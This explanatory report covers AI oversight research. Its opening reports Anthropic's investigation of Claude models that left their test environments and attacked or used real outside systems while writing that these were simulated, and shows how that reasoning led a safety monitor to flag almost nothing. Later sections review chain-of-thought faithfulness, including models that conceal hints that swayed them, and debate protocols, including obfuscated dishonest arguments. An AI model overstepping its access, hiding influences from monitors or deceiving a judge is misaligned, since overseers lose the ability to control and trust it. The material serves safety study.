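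The transcripts settled most questions about what the models had done, including which outside systems they had reached and what they had changed there. Mistakes about such facts are fairly easy to correct. For example, Anthropic first wrote that a model had entered several neighbouring systems, and later corrected the number to one.

Finding the right transcripts was harder. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, but that search missed some runs with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious, though the automatic scan or Claude could have missed some.

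Anthropic had to infer the models' motives. The July report suggested that they had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models had often written this in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. The investigators showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in only 1 per cent of cases. Some of the gap probably arises because the copies were asked directly, whereas the model had ignored the question in 27 per cent of cases.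 But in the other 72 per cent, it had described the results as part of the simulation. Anthropic concludes that the model's reading of the evidence was biased towards carrying on.

The investigators also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model still went outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, the same as without the signs. A line stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 per cent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, the weaker signs should have made it go ahead less often.

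Another experiment suggests that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns when placed immediately before its next turn, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's turns came in between.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote plainly that it had found a real company's website, but treated the company as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

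A single log records what happened once and can't show how likely it was, so a reader can mistake a rare outcome for reliable behaviour. In one case, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When investigators reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it always stopped.

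These experiments are limited because each rerun starts partway through a series of bad actions, which the model may simply continue, and because language models did much of the grading. The investigators also used tools that read a model's internal activity, and found weak signs of doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. They say they trust the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since the written reasoning misled the company in July. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

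The written reasoning made an automatic monitor less effective too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it classed the activity as allowed on the basis of the model's claims about a simulation. That is about 19 flags in a run of nearly 1,900 actions, as many as a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise on a harmless run of the same length. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

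But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing when it couldn't see the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers report how much better a monitor performs when it sees the reasoning as well as the actions. Seeing the reasoning helped the monitor in this incident but hurt it in the other. Developers could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either version. This would have caught both incidents, but developers would have to deal with the false alarms from both versions.

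## Are the written steps the ones that produced the answer?

An auditor may find every step of a trace correct and still not know whether the model relied on those steps. For example, Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 was sound arithmetic but a false account of how it got 95. Researchers can test for reliance without looking inside the network, either by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, or by changing the question and seeing whether the reasoning mentions the change.

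### Rerunning a model from altered reasoning

Chain-of-thought replay means changing a model's written reasoning and rerunning the model. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several early versions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model with 175 billion weights answer multiple-choice questions and saved its reasoning, which averaged four sentences. They then altered the reasoning and had the model answer again.

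The simplest change is to cut the reasoning short. The researchers kept none of it, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, asking the model for an answer each time. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model had multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chosen 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67 per cent.

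They scored each test by plotting how often the model still gave its original answer against how much of the reasoning they had left intact, and taking the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
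| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra and almost ignored it for easy science questions. The reasoning also often changed the answer on the logic questions, but it barely improved accuracy there.

If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the answer stays the same after part of the reasoning is cut, the model could have reached it before writing anything, though the reasoning might still correctly describe why. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it. Today's reasoning models often correct themselves, so this test could make a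 model that corrects errors look like one that ignores its own reasoning.

Researchers ran two further tests for computation that doesn't show in the written reasoning. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which give the model as many extra tokens to compute with but no content. Accuracy didn't rise, so the extra computation alone didn't produce the benefit of reasoning. In the second, they paraphrased the reasoning, which would destroy a code hidden in the exact choice of words. Performance stayed about the same, which is evidence against such a code in that model, though the test would have missed a code that survives rewording.

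Lanham and colleagues also found that on most tasks, larger, more capable models relied less on their written reasoning. A model depends less on written steps when it can answer without them.

### Which sentence changed the outcome?

By 2025, reasoning models were writing far more than four sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. At this length, it is useful to know which sentences mattered.

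Cutting the trace at each sentence and forcing an answer gives a misleading measure of how much each sentence matters. Suppose an early sentence sets out a plan that leads to a decisive calculation 50 sentences later. If we force an answer just after the plan, the model hasn't done the calculation yet and will probably get the answer wrong, so the plan looks useless. The calculation gets all the credit, even though the model was almost certain to do it once it had the plan.

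Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning every time:

1. They kept the trace up to and including a given sentence, and had the model continue 100 times.
2. They deleted that sentence, and had the model write a replacement and continue, again 100 times.
3. They discarded the reruns in which the replacement meant much the same as the original, and compared the two sets of final answers.

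One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, which has only three digits. The model might later write that it should check its answer by converting the number to decimal. The researchers measure the effect of such a sentence as the sum of q × log(q/p) over all the answers, where q is an answer's share of the continuations with the sentence and p is its share without it. If 70 per cent of continuations with the sentence reached 19, compared with 30 per cent of those without it, the result would be about 0.34. It would be 0 if the sentence made no difference.

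By this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model planned, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered less, although they had looked most important when the researchers forced an answer. The researchers checked these results by blocking the model's access to one sentence at a time and measuring the effect on later sentences. The two methods agreed in 19 of the 20 traces, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

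Resampling is less artificial than inserting a mistake because the model writes the replacement itself. Anthropic's investigators later did something similar when they reran the transcripts of Claude's break-ins from chosen points. But the method works only where the outcome varies, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. It also can't reveal an influence that never appears in the reasoning, because every rerun starts from the same prompt and anything in the prompt that biases the model affects them all.

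### Planting a hint

Researchers use hint tests to check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They take a question, add a cue that points to a wrong option, and see whether the model switches to that option. If it does, they search the reasoning for any mention of the cue.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models usually don't mention the planted hints they follow. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports an extreme case in two families of open models, where the hint was a user writing "I think the answer is X." In 109 chains of thought, a model had given in to this suggestion on a factual question. A keyword search flagged two of them, but neither referred to the suggestion.

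Other recent results look much better. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which also used keyword matching, 12 models acknowledged a hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its traces and never in its final answers.

The answer also depends on what counts as disclosure. A model can note that the user is a conservative, then argue for the conservative position without ever writing that it chose the position to suit the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, count a trace as disclosure only if it records the decision to tailor the answer. If half of a model's answers follow the cue and the traces for 60 per cent of those record that decision, the model adopts the user's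 preference without disclosing it in 20 per cent of all cases (0.5 × (1 − 0.6)).

The study tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue to the user's views was either a summary of them or raw material, such as emails, that implied them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Every model recorded its decision in its reasoning less often when it had to infer the user's preference, and less often when the cue came through a tool. The difference in recording rates between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. This is a problem for the oversight of agents, which get much of their information through tools.

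### Does hard reasoning have to appear in the text?

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the usual hint tests are too easy to be good evidence about dangerous tasks. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Later passes can look up activations from earlier ones, but in a standard model a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a token. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results. The text is then part of the computation and must carry information about it. A model can follow a simple hint without writing down any intermediate steps, so it can write any justification.

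Researchers tested this on Google's Gemini models by hiding the hint in a calculation. The prompt might give a longer version of "the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4" instead of naming option C. The models often followed simple hints and frequently concealed that they had. They followed complex hints little more often than chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly. For each type of hint, they measured how often the model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it picked the same wrong option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged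 from 3 percentage points in two open models to 38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero in most models and to 5 points in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always said so.

This supports the argument, but a task that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force a stronger one to do so. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much better each model decoded a hint when it could reason first. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did, gaining at most 12 percentage points, whereas GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56.

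Much of the openness also seems to be habit. Even when a model could decode a hint without writing anything, it followed the hint silently in at most 30 per cent of cases. The researchers hadn't told any model to hide its reasoning, and a model with a reason to hide it may drop the habit.

The figures on complex hints may also be low because a model that can work out a hint becomes less willing to follow it once it has to reason about it. The experiment can't rule this out, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* offers some support. In one model, reasoning before answering cut the rate of giving in to a user's wrong suggestion from 90 to 1 per cent on arithmetic, but only from 96 to 65 per cent on factual questions. The suggestion needed no decoding in either case. On arithmetic, working out the sum seems to have given the model a reason to reject the suggestion.

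The argument also doesn't cover a model's motives, since a model may have to write out a calculation but doesn't have to write why it wants the result. Deciding to please a user takes hardly any computation, which may be why the models that Gema and colleagues tested could leave it out. An agent planning a complicated theft would probably have to write down much of the plan, and a monitor could recognise the plan whatever the motive. But an agent could slightly favour one supplier in every recommendation without having any plan to write down. Even when a model has to write out its intermediate results, it could in principle use a form that no monitor understands. Dhoot and colleagues measured whether models wrote out the decoding, but not whether a monitor could follow it.

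### Scoring faithfulness and monitorability

Hint tests have a practical weakness as well. As models get better at ignoring planted cues, there are fewer changed answers to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. A faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They show a second model a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

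NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chain of thought of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raised the accuracy of predictions from 68.3 to 77.8 per cent. That is 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, so the NSG is about 30 per cent.

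Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two details. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with normalized simulatability gains (NSGs) of 11 to 37 per cent, and the results held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of user-facing explanations. A model's own explanations also scored 2 to 4 points higher than those other models wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information an outsider can't get from the answers alone.

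But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the four men.

In the three small models Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied, seeing the chain of thought made predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate when the changed detail altered a model's answer. In one example, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The model's reasoning about the first patient dismissed genetic risk and settled on glucose as the main factor, but its answer changed for the second patient. All three predictors expected this change when they hadn't seen the reasoning, but not when they had. This is worrying because people would most want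 an explanation in such cases, and a good average can hide the errors.

NSG also measures something looser than faithfulness to the internal computation. Claude's schoolbook account of addition is false, but it would lead an observer to expect correct sums, which Claude mostly produces. A low score can also partly reflect inconsistency, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimate that inconsistency limits one model they tested to an NSG of 78 per cent. The model scored 36 per cent, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

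Monitorability is the narrower question of whether a particular monitor can detect a particular influence. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI devised a measure for it, called g-mean², which Lewis-Lim and colleagues also use. Some answers would have matched the cue anyway, and nobody can tell which ones, so the measure compares runs with and without the cue. If a model picks option C in 20 per cent of runs without a cue and 60 per cent with one, the cue accounts for at least 40 of those 60 points, or two-thirds of the C answers. The measure credits a monitor that flags half of the C answers with catching 0.5 ÷ 0.667, or 75 per cent, of what it needed to catch, and caps this credit at 100 per cent.

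False alarms lower the score. Suppose that the monitor correctly stays silent in 90 per cent of the runs without a cue, and in 90 per cent of the runs in which the model saw the cue but picked something else. Then:

g-mean² = 0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.675

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The measure is slightly generous, because a monitor can get full credit by flagging two-thirds of the C answers even if some of them had nothing to do with the cue.

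NSG and g-mean² can change separately. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained their models to reason more briefly, NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models became less consistent. G-mean² was largely unchanged except under the heaviest compression. In general, training that optimizes a model's traces can make them less informative.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

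Li and colleagues argue that claims about reasoning traces often run together four properties:

| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see the reasoning? | The text that the developer makes available |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the internal computation? | Readings of the model's activations, and interventions on them |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given behaviour? | The monitor's accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |
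| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour? | Interventions on candidate parts |

In their first case study, a monitor failed for reasons that had little to do with faithfulness. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern of activations associated with identifying a flaw, and suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases. This is modest evidence that the computation behind the stated reasoning step affected the answer.

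A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, so it could grade an analysis even if the reasoning was unfaithful. Its accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by grading every analysis as correct.

In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. All three jurors accepted this claim, but two human experts rejected the analysis. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first one, so the copy fits. Across all cases, the jury graded 12 of the 16 incorrect analyses too highly.

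The researchers deliberately included many cases that a monitor had got wrong, so the score of 0.42 doesn't estimate how such a jury would do in ordinary use. When they asked only whether each analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66 against the same baseline of 0.53, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The study still shows that a monitor can be given all the relevant information and be unable to use it.

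In the second case study, the researchers told the same DeepSeek model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model switched from the right answer to the professor's. The monitor, GPT-5.4, then read 22 traces, half of them from runs in which the answer had switched, and classified them all correctly. This score isn't evidence that the reasoning in the traces helped, because GPT-5.4 also had the correct answers and could have done equally well by checking whether the model's answer was wrong.

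Li and colleagues also searched for the part of the network responsible for the professor's influence. They copied activations from runs without the professor into runs with the professor, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer. They ran seven tests and found no compact site where copying worked better in the switched cases than in comparison cases. The influence may be spread across the network, or the tests may have missed the site. Lindsey and colleagues, however, did trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a hint. Of the written traces that Li and colleagues examined, 73 per cent mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't prove that the trace describes the professor's influence correctly.

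The unknown mechanism doesn't matter to someone who only wants to catch swayed answers. But to show students the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, a university would need evidence that this study doesn't provide.

### What developers disclose

All of these experiments need access to the reasoning, and for the strongest models outsiders mostly depend on what the developers report. In late 2025, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's tests, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They looked for five things: outside access to the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture, readability, faithfulness, how often monitors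 miss harmful behaviour, and how much the reasoning helps monitors. All three companies fully reported only the last and partially reported the other four.

Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests for faithfulness, because no single test catches every problem. Hint tests can expose justifications that a model made up after settling on an answer. Cutting or editing the reasoning can show whether the answer depends on its content, and paraphrasing it can reveal a hidden code. None of the three companies reports the full set.

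AI companies' own reports suggest that monitoring is getting harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra and said the model can do far more tasks without any written reasoning. This shift would weaken the argument of Emmons and colleagues. Press reports attributed it to a "looped" design, which lets a model do more computation before it writes a token, but OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed this. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning readable and informative.

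OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. A model would probably need this ability to hide anything, though a model that has it won't necessarily use it that way.

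Developers have reasons to keep raw reasoning private, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. But without access to it, nobody outside the company can repeat a developer's tests. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders. In early 2026, several companies gave METR the raw reasoning of internal models for a risk assessment.

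## Can debate let a weak judge check what it cannot follow?

The jury of three OpenAI models that accepted a false claim about null characters had all the code but no opponent to point out the mistake. Debate can supply one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

In a debate, two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, and whatever one side gains, the other loses. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments about either place. Each side is meant to choose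 its strongest objection, so that a short exchange leads to the same verdict as a full discussion. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Narrowing a dispute

Suppose there are eight invoices, for £12, £7, £30, £5, £18, £9, £4 and £21. They add up to £106, but Alice claims the total is £116. The judge has no time to add up all eight.

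1. Alice splits the total into £54 for the first four invoices and £62 for the last four. Bob disputes the £62.
2. Alice splits the £62 into £27 and £35. Bob disputes the £35.
3. Alice splits the £35 into £4 and £31. Bob disputes the £31.
4. The judge looks at the last invoice, which is for £21, and Bob wins.

The judge does three small additions and reads one invoice. The judge checks that each pair of subtotals adds up to the figure being split, so a wrong total always leaves at least one wrong subtotal for Bob to dispute. If Alice had claimed the correct total, £106, she could have given correct subtotals at every split, and Bob would have ended up disputing an invoice that matched her figure. A million invoices would need only 20 splits. But the judge can avoid adding up all the invoices only because Bob does so to find out which half to dispute.

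Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below a huge limit, where the judge adds subtotals and finally tests whether one number is prime. They also imagine debaters narrowing a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long to a single inference that the judge can follow.

### How much could a judge check in principle?

Irving and colleagues estimate the limits of debate by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat this as a rough definition of "feasible" computation.

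If one system can give the judge a proof, the judge can check any claim in the class NP. For example, to prove that a number is not prime, the system can give one of its factors, and the judge only has to divide. In symbols, the claim q is true if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some proof x that the judge H accepts.

If Bob may reply, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob's reply y is. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited version of Go. A written proof might have to cover an astronomical number of possible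 replies, but two perfect players can answer the question by playing one game. The judge only needs to know the rules and count the score.

This theorem assumes both sides play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not a forecast of what trained models will do.

A single prover can also convince a polynomial-time judge of anything in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir showed in 1992. Such proofs rely on methods like sumcheck, which evaluates a formula at random points and is also used in cryptographic proofs of inference. Nobody has such a formula for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem fails when a computation can query a "black box", which returns answers without revealing how it works. Debate still works in that case, which is the main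 theoretical reason for having two debaters.

### One flaw that neither side can find

Bob could find the wrong invoice by doing some arithmetic, but debaters can't always find the error. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw the honest debater couldn't locate, even though both knew there was one. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

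One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime and keeps halving the range of possible factors, asserting each time that neither half contains one. Bob knows this is false but would have to factor the number to know which half to dispute. If Bob guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that really isn't a factor, and Alice will look right.

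Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone for long, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. But they also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two sentences is false. If A is true, it is the "if" sentence, and otherwise it is the claim that A is true. Alice can defend each sentence by splitting it in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 parts, and exactly one is false. If neither side knows whether Alice's chosen statements are true, Bob can only say that each part has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being false.

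If one of an argument's 1,024 parts is flawed, a judge who checks one part at random will find it sound 99.9 per cent of the time, and would have to check 512 parts for an even chance of finding the flaw. An honest argument with 1,024 true parts looks almost the same, and a dishonest opponent can claim, as Bob does, that it contains a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument from the physics experiments, the largest disagreement about any single part was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure to pick the right side.

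Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It uses arguments that a debater can search completely. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole argument, the other, Bob, names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can always find the flaw because each step is simple enough to check separately.

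Under their theorem, the honest debater can defend an argument of T steps in time roughly proportional to T log T, which is not much more than writing it out takes. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, and the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The theorem assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument by reading it, that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement at every step, and that people always give the same answer to the same question. The debate format also lets each side question separate copies of the other that can't coordinate their answers.

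A second theorem drops the assumption that people always agree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study on the grounds that a person would have a 75 per cent chance of finding a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters whether they see a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75 per cent. The honest side then has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning, and repetition can raise that chance.

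The second theorem also requires that if the chance of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the chance of the final conclusion shifts by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of ratings the judge needs grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. If K is constant, so is the number of ratings, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a version that the researchers formalised in Lean uses different constants.

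The other problem is length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI's own computation is short, the version that people could judge may be far too long to produce. For example, if the human version needs the cube of the number of steps the AI takes, 1,000 steps become a billion.

### Bob states a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob states how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part to split further. In each round, she scores points by predicting whether Bob's earlier probability was too high or too low compared with the ones he now gives for the smaller parts. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

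Suppose that one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing by defending the false claim.

But Bob could do the same to an honest argument. If a conclusion needs all ten parts to be true, he can make it look doubtful by giving each part a 90 per cent chance. The researchers therefore require the argument to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so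 ρ is 4. If the claim needed all of 100 studies to be right, ρ would be 100.

The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every part correctly and the splits are ρ-stable, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where d is the depth of the splitting. If these conditions each hold for all but a fraction γ of questions, so does the result for all but 2γ.
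- **Soundness:** For any strategy that Alice adopts, there is a Bob who keeps Alice's average score to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly. Bob can make η smaller by using more computing power.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol will reject the claim, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one.

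This guarantee covers only Alice's average score over many questions, so the judge can still be misled about a particular one. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then learns a good response to it. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him its way requires knowing the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way. The bound on Bob's computation also grows eightfold with each extra part in a split. That is a factor of about a billion for 10 parts, and for 99 the bound is far too large to be useful.

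The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

### Checking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into parts and answers each one. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case Alice loses, or picks a part at random to examine further.

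Suppose again that a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 must be wrong. Checking one of the 66 at random would then find a mistake at least about 26 per cent of the time. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and a random check might have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

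For other ways of combining parts, Bob gives each part a weight so that any set of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it serves as ρ. If Bob then picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of hitting a mistake is at least 1/ρ whenever mistakes have reversed the conclusion. Here, he can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a sum of about 3.9.

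When the argument has d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough for a 99 per cent chance of catching the claim. If the argument splits into 99 parts at the first level, and each part splits into 99 more at every level after that, checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion parts.

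Unlike in the prover-estimator theorem, this guarantee applies to every individual question, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The guarantee assumes that both sides accept the rule for combining the parts, that an honest Alice can answer each part and find splits with sensitivity of at most ρ, and that human judgement is right about the last part. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which parts are false.

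Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. For a given tree of claims whose final questions are all different, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement on the order of ρᵈ times. This limits the use of debate for long chains of strict reasoning. If a proof is split once into 1,000 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them, ρ is 1,000, and random checks are hardly better than reading everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give such arguments to a proof checker like Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

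### Can one prover be enough?

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful. They ask when a single untrusted prover could convince a judge that the result of a computation that relies on human judgement is correct. This isn't possible in general, because the result might depend on every human answer, and the judge would then have to check them all.

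Their protocols cover two special cases. In one, the conclusion must stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. If ε is 1 per cent, the conclusion can be wrong only if more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. In that case, 459 random checks would miss every wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time, even if there are a million answers. The judge must also confirm that the prover asked the right questions, since later questions can depend on earlier answers. The prover therefore commits to the record at the start and proves that the questions follow from it.

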